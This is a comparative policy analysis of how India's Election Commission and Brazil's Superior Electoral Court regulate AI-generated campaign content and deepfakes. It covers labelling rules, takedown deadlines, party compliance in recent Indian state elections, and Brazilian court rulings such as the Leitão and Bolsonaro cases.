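If a party posts an unlabelled AI-made video of a rival confessing to a crime, the platform must ask whether the video is synthetic, check the answer and add a label. If the video is unlawful, as a defamatory one may well be, an authorised official can order the platform to remove it within three hours. Neither step requires the party's agreement. In practice this gives the commission much of what it asked for in May 2024, and the platform has a strong reason to comply because it could otherwise lose its legal protection.

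The commission treats the two sets of obligations as parts of one system. In April 2026 it reminded parties of both the labels and the three-hour limit and announced that officials had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts since 15 March, according to *Political Parties to remove fake content on social media platforms* (2026). That total covers breaches of every kind, so it does not show how many AI posts were removed or how many belonged to parties.

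At each step, though, the duty falls on the platform. A party that breaks the advisory risks losing a post, but it can put up another. Some things the commission asks for, such as keeping internal records or warning the staff responsible, have no counterpart in the platform rules. Other breaches may not give officials grounds to order a removal. For example, an AI-made crowd scene with a label smaller than the commission's 10% minimum probably satisfies the IT Rules and breaks no other law. Removal orders also achieve little on closed services such as WhatsApp.

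On their own, the advisories of May 2024 and January 2025 bind nobody. The first mostly repeats laws that already applied, and the second is a request. The October 2025 advisory is closer to a binding rule for recognised parties, because the commission wrote it as an order and invoked Article 324, which makes it easier to read as a "lawful direction" under the Symbols Order. That reading is plausible, but the commission has never acted on it, and a party deciding whether to label a video has little reason to fear it.

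The new platform rules may have weakened the commission's position. Its power under *Mohinder Singh Gill* is greatest on matters the law does not cover, and the law has covered labels since February 2026. A party could argue that the government considered a 10% label and rejected it, so the commission cannot reinstate it by letter. The commission could answer that the IT Rules regulate platforms and leave the conduct of parties to it. Its legal position would be stronger if it wrote the labelling duty and graduated penalties into the Symbols Order, which the Supreme Court has upheld.

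## Did Indian parties do what the advisories asked?

Indian parties mostly did not label AI content as the advisories asked. The most careful count, in Bellingcat's *How India’s Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*, covers a month of posts by four state party organisations. Of the 98 posts identified as containing AI imagery, only five carried an AI label. The commission also asked parties to take down deepfakes within three hours, but nobody appears to have published takedown times, so the evidence on compliance is limited to a handful of cases.

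### The 2024 general election

In February 2024, before the commission wrote to parties, 15 organisations and more than 200 people signed an open letter with a milder request, asking parties to pledge not to make deceptive synthetic media. No party made the pledge, according to Waghre.

Parties were open about much of the AI they used in that campaign. New Lines reported that in West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister who was 80 and too ill to appear in public, urging people to "save the country and the state". Some party conduct was deceptive. A representative of the opposition Congress party helped spread a synthetic video of a film actor praising the party, and the head of the BJP's digital operation tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic.

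Nobody seems to have counted party posts before and after the commission's letter of 6 May, which arrived midway through the voting. Such a count could have shown whether the letter made a difference. The fact-checkers Alt News and BOOM reported that AI accounted for little of the false material they debunked during the campaign, but their findings cover all sources, not just parties. Waghre thinks parties held back because the technology and their own capacity were limited, not out of restraint.

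The worst known failure of the three-hour limit involved the BJP's Maharashtra audio clips that November. The three hours start only when the commission notifies a party, and it may never have notified the BJP. The commission's next advisory, two months later, did not mention the clips.

### Delhi, early 2025

In Delhi, the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) was in government and the BJP was trying to unseat it. National Herald's *Transparency on AI use in poll campaigns* describes an AI video from AAP in which B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and died in 1956, blesses the AAP leader Arvind Kejriwal. The BJP filed several police complaints about other videos, which it said AAP had edited with AI to attack Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Home Minister Amit Shah and other BJP leaders. The police opened a case. AAP called the accusations politically driven, as BOOM's *ECI Mandates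 Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content* reported.

The commission first asked for labels while this dispute was under way. Its request cited no violations by any party, so neither side learned from it whether AAP's videos had broken a rule. The police case does not appear to have produced a public answer before the vote either.

The advisories did not lead the BJP to start labelling its own AI videos. Waghre singles out its Delhi and Assam units for repeatedly posting AI material that demonised Muslims and Congress leaders during 2025, and finds that few, if any, of these posts followed the labelling guidelines. Alt News reported that the Delhi and West Bengal units shared more such videos in December, including one in which a mosquito coil drove away Muslims as if they were insects.

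### Bihar, late 2025

Bihar's parties were already campaigning with AI by August 2025, when *Loudspeakers To Language Models* (Rizwan and Srivastava, 2025) described it as the state's newest campaign worker. The commission issued its advisory that October, amid complaints about misleading AI content.

Bihar was the first election in which compliance could be measured, because labels had to cover 10% of the picture. No one appears to have audited party accounts there. The commission had also told parties to keep records of all their AI campaign material, which would have made a count fairly easy, but it has published nothing based on those records. Waghre reports that personalised AI messages and simulated appearances by dead politicians were used in Bihar too, but does not say how many there were or whether they carried labels.

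### How much party material carried labels in 2026

Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry voted in April 2026. Bellingcat's figures cover the official accounts of the main rivals in two of these states during December 2025, two months after the commission set the 10% standard.

| Official accounts | Posts checked | AI posts | Labelled as AI | AI posts judged hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
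| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 | 0 | 24 |
| Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Trinamool Congress, West Bengal | 357 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The journalists looked at every political photo and video the parties posted on Facebook, Instagram and X that month, counting each item once. They identified AI content by eye, from signs such as unnaturally smooth textures or several people with the same face. This method tends to miss convincing AI images unless they are labelled, so the true labelling rate was probably below 5%.

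Two points favour the parties. Bellingcat looked for the label "AI-generated", but the commission also accepts "Digitally Enhanced" and "Synthetic Content". More importantly, the commission wrote its October advisory to apply during elections and did not announce these elections until 15 March, so a party could argue that it did not have to label AI content in December.

Parties were still posting unlabelled videos at the end of the campaign, when that excuse no longer applied. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) describes 19 AI videos about the elections that fact-checkers found through keyword searches. The videos were from January to April and covered every contest except Puducherry. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Several were on official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the Dravida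 Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), which then governed Tamil Nadu. A keyword search cannot show how common unlabelled videos were, but these examples are informative because many were harmless. One BJP reel celebrated the listing of a royal burial site in Assam as a UNESCO World Heritage Site, and Congress and the DMK used AI to present their manifestos. Labelling such videos would have had almost no downside for the parties, so the most likely explanation is that nobody in the campaign thought labels mattered.

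Congress used AI in a larger share of its Assam posts than the BJP did (21% against 14%), and it was the only party that labelled any of its AI posts. Its spokesperson, Aman Wadud, told Bellingcat that some of its videos were obviously made with AI and that the party had no intention to mislead. But the commission had asked for labels on all AI material, deceptive or not.

There is less evidence from the other three places. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) describes AI images of Modi that circulated in Kerala and Assam as supposed behind-the-scenes proof that he staged his campaign photographs. In Tamil Nadu, a fake cover of the magazine Frontline predicted a wave of support for the film star Vijay, and the magazine blamed supporters of his party. Neither case involved an official account. In Puducherry, the chief electoral officer republished the labelling guidance, but neither Rizwan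 nor The Quint records a local AI fake, perhaps because few people were looking for one in a territory with only 30 seats.

### Two videos by the BJP in Assam

On 15 September 2025 the BJP's Assam account posted a video called "Assam without BJP". The Wire reported that it showed Muslims taking over the state's tea estates and airport, warned of a population that would be 90% Muslim, and used AI images of Rahul Gandhi and the state Congress president, Gaurav Gogoi, to suggest links with Pakistan. SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities* reports that Congress's police complaint named the BJP's state president and social media convener, and alleged a breach of the Model Code among other offences. That allegation was weak, because the code would not come into force for another six months. The BJP deleted the video after it had received about 5 million views, Alt News reported.

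In February 2026 the same party organisation posted an AI-generated video of Himanta Biswa Sarma, the state's chief minister, shooting at a picture of two men in skull caps, one of them Gogoi, who is Hindu. The captions included "No Mercy" and "Foreigner-free Assam". The party deleted the video after an outcry, and a spokesperson, Rupam Goswami, told Bellingcat that the person responsible had been punished and expelled.

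The deletion is the closest any known case comes to what the commission asked for in May 2024. But Sarma defended the video as "symbolic" and talked of posting it again with the men labelled as Bangladeshis. Public anger seems a better explanation for the deletion than the advisory. Petitioners went to the Supreme Court, which sent them to the High Court in Guwahati, and Congress made another police complaint. Wadud said in March that he knew of no police action on either of his party's complaints.

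A label would have done little about the shooting video, because the video was offensive whether or not anyone believed it was real. The same is true of most of the BJP posts that Bellingcat classed as hateful. Joyojeet Pal, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Bellingcat that Indian politicians no longer much care whether such images look real, because the images work by confirming what viewers already believe.

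### What the commission counted

The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) reports that the commission had acted on 11,000 social media posts since 15 March. By 19 April people had also filed 323,099 complaints through C-Vigil, the commission's app for reporting breaches of the Model Code, and officials had resolved 96% of them within the target of 100 minutes.

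With a three-hour half-life, a Facebook post removed 100 minutes after it appeared would miss about 68% of the views it would otherwise get. But the commission counted the 100 minutes from the complaint, not the post, and did not say how many complaints concerned AI or what counted as resolving one. The action taken on the 11,000 posts might have been a removal, a police case, a clarification or a rebuttal, so some of them may still be online. The commission said it was monitoring posts for breaches of the code, threats to law and order, and false claims about the voting process, but it did not list missing AI labels.

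The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a campaign group based in the Netherlands, gave a far less flattering account of Assam. It recorded 119 alleged breaches of the code, 15 of them linked to Sarma's personal account. None led to a public takedown, warning or penalty, and all the posts were still up weeks later, according to BOOM (2026). Both this account and the commission's can be true, because the commission's total covers five elections and many kinds of post, while DAHRD decided for itself what counted as a breach. If nobody reported these posts to the commission or the party, the three-hour limit never applied to them.

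### How the authorities treated each side

AAP, in opposition nationally, faced a police case within days of posting its videos of Modi and Shah. Congress, in opposition in Assam, complained about the BJP twice, with no known result. The difference may have more to do with who controls the police than with the commission. Delhi's police answer to the national home ministry, which Shah ran, and Assam's police answer to the state government, which Sarma led. Police elsewhere have protected other parties' leaders. In May 2024 the police in Kolkata, then under a Trinamool government, threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, dancing. Modi called a similar video of himself a "delight".

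The commission's own record is harder to judge. It answered the Delhi dispute with an advisory to all parties, and is not publicly known to have penalised any party over AI. It could say that no election was under way when the Assam video appeared in September 2025, but not when the BJP posted the Maharashtra clips on the eve of voting. Its silence on the clips does not prove bias, but opposition parties already accused it of favouring the government, and a published decision would have given them less to complain about.

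### Would parties have behaved differently without the advisories?

No one counted labels on party posts before January 2025, when the commission first asked for them. But even if no posts had labels before then, the advisories could have raised the share of posts with labels by at most five percentage points in Bellingcat's sample.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem for judging the amount and kind of AI content. The advisories may have deterred parties from making some of the worst deepfakes, but the rise in AI use would hide that effect. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Inside an IT cell just for Gen Z* that AI visuals became a prominent part of the BJP's output after student protests in July 2026.

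One set of figures weakly suggests that a rule had an effect. The Federal's *Assam election saw industrial-scale AI disinformation campaign* (2026) gives DAHRD's monthly counts of AI posts in Assam as 70 in January, 58 in February and 18 in March, when the Model Code came into force. The fall could equally reflect the new platform rules of 20 February, the outcry over the shooting video, or a campaign that had finished most of its posting early. DAHRD's totals also vary between reports. BOOM gives 432 likely AI posts from November to early April, while The Quint gives 158 among 8,635 posts.

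Much of the material also comes from accounts that the commission's advisories do not cover. One Instagram account, Politooons, which made polished videos supporting the BJP's themes, drew 40.2 million views, or 88% of all views of the AI posts that DAHRD tracked. BOOM's report does not identify the account's owner. If Politooons is independent of the party, perfect compliance by every official account in Assam would have affected at most 12% of those views.

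Party money may be behind some of these accounts. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation* traces supposedly third-party political content to consultancies and smaller firms, including Varahe Analytics, which it links to the BJP, and Inclusive Minds, which it links to Congress. A party that wants to avoid labels can therefore follow the rules on its own accounts and pay others to post unlabelled content.

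Private messages are even harder to regulate. In West Bengal in 2026, a video that seemed to show the politician Humayun Kabir discussing a deal with the BJP to split the Muslim vote spread through WhatsApp groups as well as on Facebook and X. Sarkar and Mittal's *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes* reports that parts of it had apparently been altered with AI, though some of the footage seemed authentic. Hours before the second phase of voting, BJP leaders shared a clip that purported to show a state minister taking bribes. Whether or not that clip was genuine, a three-hour takedown limit would have helped little so close to the vote.

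### The seven state elections of 2027

Officials expect the number of deepfakes to grow. Seven states are due to vote in 2027, and intelligence agencies are watching Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur most closely, according to *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026). One official predicted that hostile groups would increase their output of fake videos of politicians from 5–10 a day to at least 100–150 as the elections approached, to overwhelm fact-checkers. Another expected them to target rural voters through WhatsApp forwards and mass calls with cloned voices. The officials gave no basis for these numbers.

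They also blamed "anti-national elements" at home and across the border, and did not mention parties. The 2026 evidence suggests a different problem, since parties' own official accounts were posting unlabelled AI material, some of it hateful. The Caravan has already found an AI video that shows Akhilesh Yadav, an opposition leader in Uttar Pradesh, dressed as a pole dancer after an imagined defeat in 2027.

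In July 2026 the commission held a conference for more than 260 of its media officers, with practical sessions on tackling misinformation (*CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation*, 2026). The training may help officials rebut fakes faster, but it gives parties no new reason to label their posts.

The 2027 state elections offer a way to test whether the advisories work. Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand vote early in the year, according to Prokerala's *ECI tightens political neutrality rules for retired officials* (2026), while Gujarat and Himachal Pradesh should vote later. For some weeks, the Model Code and the labelling advisory will apply to a party's accounts in Punjab but not to the same party's accounts in Gujarat, though both will have the same platform rules and AI tools. A researcher could measure the share of AI posts with labels in both groups of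 states, before and after the commission announces the early elections. If the share rises more in the states that are voting, the advisory is the most likely cause.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%, with no change in the other states, the researcher would need only roughly 100 AI posts from each group of states in each period, though in practice more, because posts from one account tend to be alike. Bellingcat found 98 AI posts on the accounts of four state party organisations in a single month. The researcher should also track unofficial accounts such as Politooons, in case parties label their own posts and move the rest elsewhere.

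## How did Brazil's electoral court come to write binding AI rules?

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, after its Portuguese initials) writes binding AI rules because Congress gave it power over online campaigning and then passed no AI rules of its own. The TSE bases its authority on three provisions in ordinary statutes, which it cites in the opening lines of both its AI resolutions (the court's term for its binding rules). India's commission, by contrast, has to derive its authority from one general phrase in the constitution.

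### Where the power comes from

The oldest provision is Article 23, item IX, of the 1965 Electoral Code, which lets the court issue the instructions it thinks suitable for carrying out the code. Article 105 of Law 9.504 of 1997, the main statute on campaigns, requires the court to issue its instructions by 5 March of an election year, after a public hearing for the parties. Article 57-J of the same law, which Congress added in 2017, matters most for AI. It requires the court to regulate internet campaigning in line with the technology available at each election. The article does not mention AI, but Congress evidently meant it to cover tools that did not exist yet.

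Under Article 105, the court may not restrict rights or set penalties different from those in the statute. It can spell out what the law already forbids but cannot create a new offence, and a ban on deepfakes comes close to creating one.

The court has more time than Congress to write rules before an election. It can issue them seven months before Brazilians vote in October, whereas the constitution bars a law that alters the electoral process from applying to an election held within a year. The Supreme Court has not applied that bar to every campaign rule, but to be sure of having AI limits in place for October 2026, Congress had to pass them by October 2025.

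For the 2026 elections, the court set up a working group in December 2025, held a public hearing on 4 February and received 326 suggestions on the advertising rules, according to the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). The judges approved the text unanimously on 2 March, three days before the deadline.

### The Supreme Court's review in 2022

The TSE had already tested its power with a harsher rule, Resolution 23.714, which targeted false claims about the electoral process. It adopted the resolution on 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour close to voting day, and then faced fines of 100,000 to 150,000 reais an hour. The court's president could extend an order to identical copies without a new case.

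The prosecutor-general, Augusto Aras, asked the Supreme Court to suspend the resolution, arguing that the TSE had taken over the legislature's job and restricted speech. Justice Edson Fachin refused, finding that the TSE had stayed within its rule-making power. The full court backed Fachin on 25 October, five days before the vote. Justice Nunes Marques, who would later draft the 2026 AI rules, dissented.

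That precedent supports the AI rules but does not settle every question about them. The 2022 resolution dealt with lies about the election itself, where an electoral court has the most obvious interest, while the AI rules also cover flattering videos that the candidate approved. The Supreme Court's review was also not wholly external, since three of its justices sit on the seven-member TSE.

The Supreme Court deferred to the TSE again in June 2025. When it rewrote the general law on platforms' liability for users' posts, it left the TSE's own rules in force until Congress legislates (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*).

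Congress had not passed binding AI rules when the court wrote its 2026 rules. The Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, but a year later the Chamber of Deputies still had not voted on it. The Chamber approved a new Electoral Code in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026) regret that no new code set out fuller rules, so they sent their own proposals to the court.

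### Labels, deepfakes and platforms: the 2024 rules

Both AI resolutions amend a standing 2019 resolution on campaign advertising, so campaigns have a single text to follow. The TSE's first AI rules are in *Resolução nº 23.732*, dated 27 February 2024.

Under the court's rules, campaigns that use synthetic images or sound in advertising must state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and must name the technology used. This label goes at the start of an audio clip, in a watermark on a still image, and on each page of printed matter that contains AI content. Campaigns need no label for improving picture or sound quality, for logos, or for the common practice of combining a candidate and an ally in one photograph. They may use labelled chatbots and avatars, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

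The deepfake ban is much stricter. It forbids anyone to help or harm a candidacy with AI-made or manipulated recordings that invent, swap or change how a person looks or sounds. The ban protects the dead and fictional characters as well as the living, and consent makes no difference. The Tamil party's speech in its late leader's voice would have been illegal in Brazil, as would a speech dubbed in the candidate's own cloned voice. The ban does not cover still images, though they need labels.

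A separate clause bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false claims or facts taken out of context and could damage the balance of the election. It applies whether or not AI was used, so it would cover a "cheap fake" like the Rahul Gandhi video with the "not" cut out.

Platforms became jointly liable if they failed to immediately remove certain content during the election period, including synthetic content without the required label. When the TSE has ordered the removal of a false claim about the voting system, lower judges must follow that decision for substantially similar posts, including those edited to evade detection, and they can give a platform less than 24 hours to comply. If a platform was paid to boost a false post, the court can also make it promote a correction to as wide an audience, free of charge. Corrections that supply facts seem to work better than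 AI labels alone, so this may be one of the more useful powers in the rules, at least for false claims about the election.

### What the court added in March 2026

The main addition in Resolution 23.755 is a blackout. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to boost new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Nunes Marques, the rapporteur (the judge who drafts the court's decision), wrote that the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point.

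Boselli and colleagues, who work at the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and two Brazilian research organisations, suspect that the court had a 2025 incident in Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's legislative election that year, an AI video showed the former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn. The Connolly video in Ireland was the same kind of fake. Against such videos, a blackout has an advantage over a takedown deadline because nobody has to decide whether a video is true before ordering its removal. A blackout will not deter an anonymous forger, but a platform can apply it quickly.

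The additions also require platforms to take down identical or equivalent posts, without a new order, once they know that an electoral judge has ordered a post's removal. In cases about synthetic content, a judge may reverse the burden of proof when the complainant would find it too hard to show manipulation. The person who posted the material must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and prove that the information is true.

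The court's rules also cover AI companies and platforms. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks, or make sexual images of candidates. Platforms must write compliance plans with measurable indicators. Boselli and colleagues welcome the plans but note that the resolution does not clearly require anyone to publish them, and that only platforms selling political promotion seem to need one.

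### Penalties, up to loss of office

The usual remedy is removal of the content, either on the platform's own initiative or on a judge's order. For deepfakes and fabricated falsehoods, a judge can add a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais under Article 57-D of Law 9.504. Prosecutors can also charge the people responsible under the Electoral Code, which already makes it a crime to spread known falsehoods about candidates or parties.

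The heaviest penalty is loss of the registration a candidate needs to run or, after the election, loss of office. This penalty applies to breaches of the deepfake ban, which the 2024 resolution treats as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. Breaches of the labelling rules and the blackout can lead to an inquiry on the same grounds.

The court uses this wording to try to stay within Article 105. Complementary Law 64 of 1990 already punishes abuse of power with loss of office, so the court did not create that penalty. It decided that a deepfake counts as such abuse. A candidate could reply that the 1990 law requires judges to weigh the seriousness of the circumstances, and that a resolution cannot declare every deepfake serious in advance. That argument seems sound for a harmless dubbed speech, but weak for a deepfake released on the eve of voting that falsely shows a candidate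 withdrawing.

### A definition nobody agreed on

By early 2026 lawyers were warning that the 2024 text contradicted itself. Coura and colleagues pointed out that the labelling article and the deepfake article use the same verbs. The first lets a campaign "create" or "alter" images and sounds with AI if it labels them, while the second bans creating or altering a person's image or voice at all. They called this a kind of self-service, in which each side picks the article that suits its case. They also thought the ban was excessive when the person had authorised the material, because it stops candidates from using avatars and dubbing to cut costs or reach more voters.

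The proposed rule depended on how the content was made. It would ban any reuse of identifiable existing material to simulate a real person, even with consent, since consent might be coerced or strategic. Campaigns could still use labelled new creations, such as a fictional narrator. The distinction would be clear on paper, but a judge often cannot tell from a finished video what went into it.

Boselli and colleagues identified two readings of the deepfake ban. Under the literal reading, any synthetic video or voice of a person is illegal, even if nobody could mistake it for real. Under the other, the ban covers only content that looks authentic. They added that, under the literal reading, the new blackout largely forbids what the law already forbade all year.

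The court did not change the definition in March, and judges continued to disagree about it. In May 2026 the court unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a 2024 candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, in a case about altered images and voices on social media. He was contesting a decision that had reversed a regional court's judgment. According to the headnote (TSE, 2026), the reversal did not require re-examining the evidence, only a different legal reading of what the regional court had already found.

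### The Bolsonaro video

On 25 July 2026 the Liberal Party nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president at a convention it streamed on YouTube. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest, so the party showed an AI-generated version of him endorsing his son (Correio Braziliense, 2026).

A federation of three parties led by Lula's Workers' Party asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video, arguing that it was illegal early campaigning and broke the deepfake ban. In mid-August, the judges still disagreed about how far the ban went and what penalties should follow, according to Fuzeira (2026) in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*. Meanwhile, the Lula and Bolsonaro campaigns were taking each other's AI content to court, Maia (2026) reported in *Deepfakes impulsionam judicialização nas campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro*.

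On 1 September the court rejected the request by 4 votes to 3. Nunes Marques, by then its president, wrote the winning opinion. He held that the convention was a closed event despite the stream, and that support "directed at the members of the party" is not necessarily propaganda aimed at voters (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). The three dissenters argued that even if the video was lawful inside the hall, it became unlawful once the party streamed it on social media. Their view seems more natural for a video about a presidential candidate on a public channel.

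The court used the case to define a deepfake. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists three conditions:

- the content is synthetic;
- it is realistic enough to confuse voters;
- it creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) describes the realism test as whether the content could simulate a real recording. Stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that nobody would take for real are therefore not deepfakes.

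The judges also held, by 5 votes to 2, that the ban covers only electoral propaganda. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 resolution, which extends the labelling and deepfake rules to political content published outside the campaign period. The two can still be consistent if that extension covers only early propaganda, which is a separate offence in Brazilian law. But much would then depend on what counts as propaganda, and a third holding, again by 4 to 3, makes early propaganda harder to prove. Under that holding, streaming a convention does not automatically turn an endorsement into early propaganda, and judges must consider the endorsement's content, language, audience and context.

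Two of the dissenters objected to the realism test. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva would have required only that the content be synthetic and meant to help or harm a candidacy, even if it was unconvincing. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques thought the text already banned deepfakes broadly. They had the better argument on the wording, since the 2024 definition contains no mention of realism.

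Six of the seven judges who voted in September had approved the March resolution, and those six split three to three. The seventh, Dias Toffoli, who had since replaced Cármen Lúcia, cast the deciding vote with Nunes Marques. The rule, under which candidates can lose their office, thus got a fixed definition only in the middle of a campaign, and the change of one judge may have decided the outcome.

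### What changed two weeks into the campaign

Official campaigning began on 16 August, when the pre-campaign period ended according to *Guia das Eleições 2026*, a guide from Bahia's regional electoral court (TRE-BA). By 1 September, campaigns had advertised for 16 days under an unsettled definition, and 33 days remained before the first round on 4 October. More than 50 pending cases could depend on the outcome, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026).

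The table compares the 2024 ban, read literally, with the rule after the judgment. The last column applies the blackout's wording, which has no realism test.

| Campaign material | Literal reading of the 2024 ban | After 1 September 2026 | New posts during the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video of a candidate, with consent | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Cartoon video avatar of a candidate | Banned | Allowed with a label | Banned |
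| Realistic AI presenter who does not exist | Banned | Banned | Banned, as a deepfake |
| AI street scene with no recognisable person | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label |

The judgment made the most difference in the second row. A campaign could now run something like Prabowo Subianto's cartoon avatar, which the literal reading would have forbidden. The judgment also gave the blackout a purpose of its own, because an avatar that is lawful for most of the campaign cannot be posted in the last three days. This answers Boselli and colleagues' complaint about overlap, though probably by accident.

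The new test protects satire, and it fits the evidence from Taiwan and India that most AI portrayals of politicians do not try to fool anyone. It works less well for attack ads, because some of the worst material in India did not need viewers to believe it was real. A crude animation that degrades an opponent no longer counts as a deepfake in Brazil, so a complainant has to use another rule, such as the ones on hate speech or false facts. A campaign might also make a fake slightly less realistic to escape the ban.

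Realism is also a matter of degree, and each judge will have to assess it quickly. It is unclear whether a label would exempt a realistic video from the ban. A campaign could argue that a large notice removes any risk of confusion. The consent clause does not address that argument, and if judges accepted it, little of the ban would remain.

### Complaints about proof, private messages and platforms

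Boselli and colleagues accept the motive for reversing the burden of proof but worry that a campaign could accuse a rival of faking a genuine recording and leave the rival to prove otherwise. Phones and editing apps often keep no record of whether anyone used AI, and a person who reposts a clip may not know where it came from. The BJP's digital chief tried a similar tactic in India in 2024.

As safeguards, the resolution lets judges reverse the burden of proof only where proof would be excessively difficult for the complainant, and requires them to give reasons. Electoral courts can also make agreements with universities to supply forensic experts. The election lawyer Alberto Rollo, quoted by The Rio Times, called the reversal a positive step, but said that AI manipulation is hard to establish with certainty even with forensic analysis. Some disputes may therefore outlast the campaign.

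Private messaging is a larger gap, because the propaganda rules do not apply to consensual messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, told The Rio Times that this gives the impression that such spaces are immune to electoral rules. The exemption protects ordinary conversation, which few people would want a court to read, but it also covers the part of WhatsApp where a fake can circulate for days and takedowns are least effective.

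Boselli and colleagues ask whether platforms' duty to remove content "immediately" begins when the content is posted, when the platform learns of it, when the platform receives a private notice, or when a court orders removal. For paid posts, another article generally makes platforms liable only if they disobey a specific court order, and its exceptions do not include unlabelled AI content. A platform could therefore argue that it has less responsibility for an unlabelled deepfake it was paid to promote than for one that a user posted for free. The researchers urged the court to state which rule prevails.

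The court's members have mostly answered their critics in general terms. Nunes Marques told colleagues in March that the changes were not meant to "threaten and punish" those taking part in the election, and that the court wanted to encourage open campaigning, especially offline. In the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), Toffoli defends the delegation. He told a seminar in the Dominican Republic in July that it had let the court respond faster than the ordinary legislative process could have, and that politicians who abused AI would lose their mandates. About a month later he voted with the majority that narrowed the ban.

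## Did Brazil's rules work in the 2024 and 2026 elections?

Brazil's electoral courts enforced their AI rules in both elections by fining candidates and ordering people to remove posts. Judges could set 24-hour deadlines for emergency orders, but some final decisions came after the vote, including one in a 2024 case that came eighteen months later. It is harder to say whether the rules changed what campaigns did, because nobody appears to have counted how much of their AI material carried the required label.

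### AI videos on TikTok in 2024

The TSE's first AI rules applied to the October 2024 elections for mayors and city councils. Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, a civic group that observes elections, tried to find out how campaigns used AI under the rules. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, by Santano, the group's general coordinator, reports the results.

From 4 September to 28 October 2024, the observers looked for AI in short TikTok videos. Facebook and Instagram had become harder to study in August, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool for tracking public posts, and made researchers apply for access to its replacement. The observers searched for terms such as "AI" and "deepfakes" together with "election", monitored 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media channels, and worked with a separate project that tracks AI disinformation.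 After running the suspect videos through TrueMedia, a free detection tool, they had a sample of 20.

Santano describes the 20 videos as mostly humorous or satirical. She gives no breakdown, so the share that tried to deceive voters is unknown. She found none with enough impact to affect a race, and she classes them all as "electorally indifferent", a term for political expression that the electoral courts leave alone. Several invented a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, two candidates for mayor of São Paulo, and Santano points out that prosecutors could still treat such videos as gender-based political violence, which is a crime in Brazil.

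Santano concludes that the findings confirm the initial effectiveness of the TSE's rules, but the data cannot support that. There is no count from before the rules, and campaigns may have used little AI because they had limited technology and capacity, as Waghre suggested of India. The keyword search also favours jokes, because it easily finds videos with "AI" in the caption, and someone who wants a fake to fool people will leave the word out. Santano acknowledges that her team had to select videos partly by hand, and that local elections may be too small to produce a fake with wide reach.

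The study suggests that conspicuous AI content was rare on TikTok in 2024, since eight weeks of monitoring and searching turned up only 20 examples. Santano does not report whether any of them was labeled.

### A fake Obama in Fortaleza

Humour did not protect Evandro Leitão, who ran for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024. He posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the voices and images of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that they appeared to say "Closed with Leitão", meaning that they backed him.

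A judge fined Leitão 15,000 reais, but the regional electoral court in Ceará overturned the fine, finding that such a video could neither help nor harm a candidacy. A TSE judge restored it, and on 8 May 2026 the full TSE unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal (TSE, *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118*, 2026).

Leitão argued that the video was plainly a joke, with crude editing, and that regional courts had come to require a deepfake to look real. The TSE answered that its ban covers any alteration of someone's image or voice for electoral purposes, whether or not the result could mislead a voter. Less than four months later, in the case of the AI video of Jair Bolsonaro, the court adopted a realism test much like the one Leitão had asked for. Under that test, Leitão's video might have needed only a label.

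By the time of the May ruling, Leitão had won the October 2024 runoff and been mayor for sixteen months. A fine of 15,000 reais that late seems unlikely to deter a candidate who thinks a video will help him win. The ruling could still guide other campaigns, but the September decision soon weakened it.

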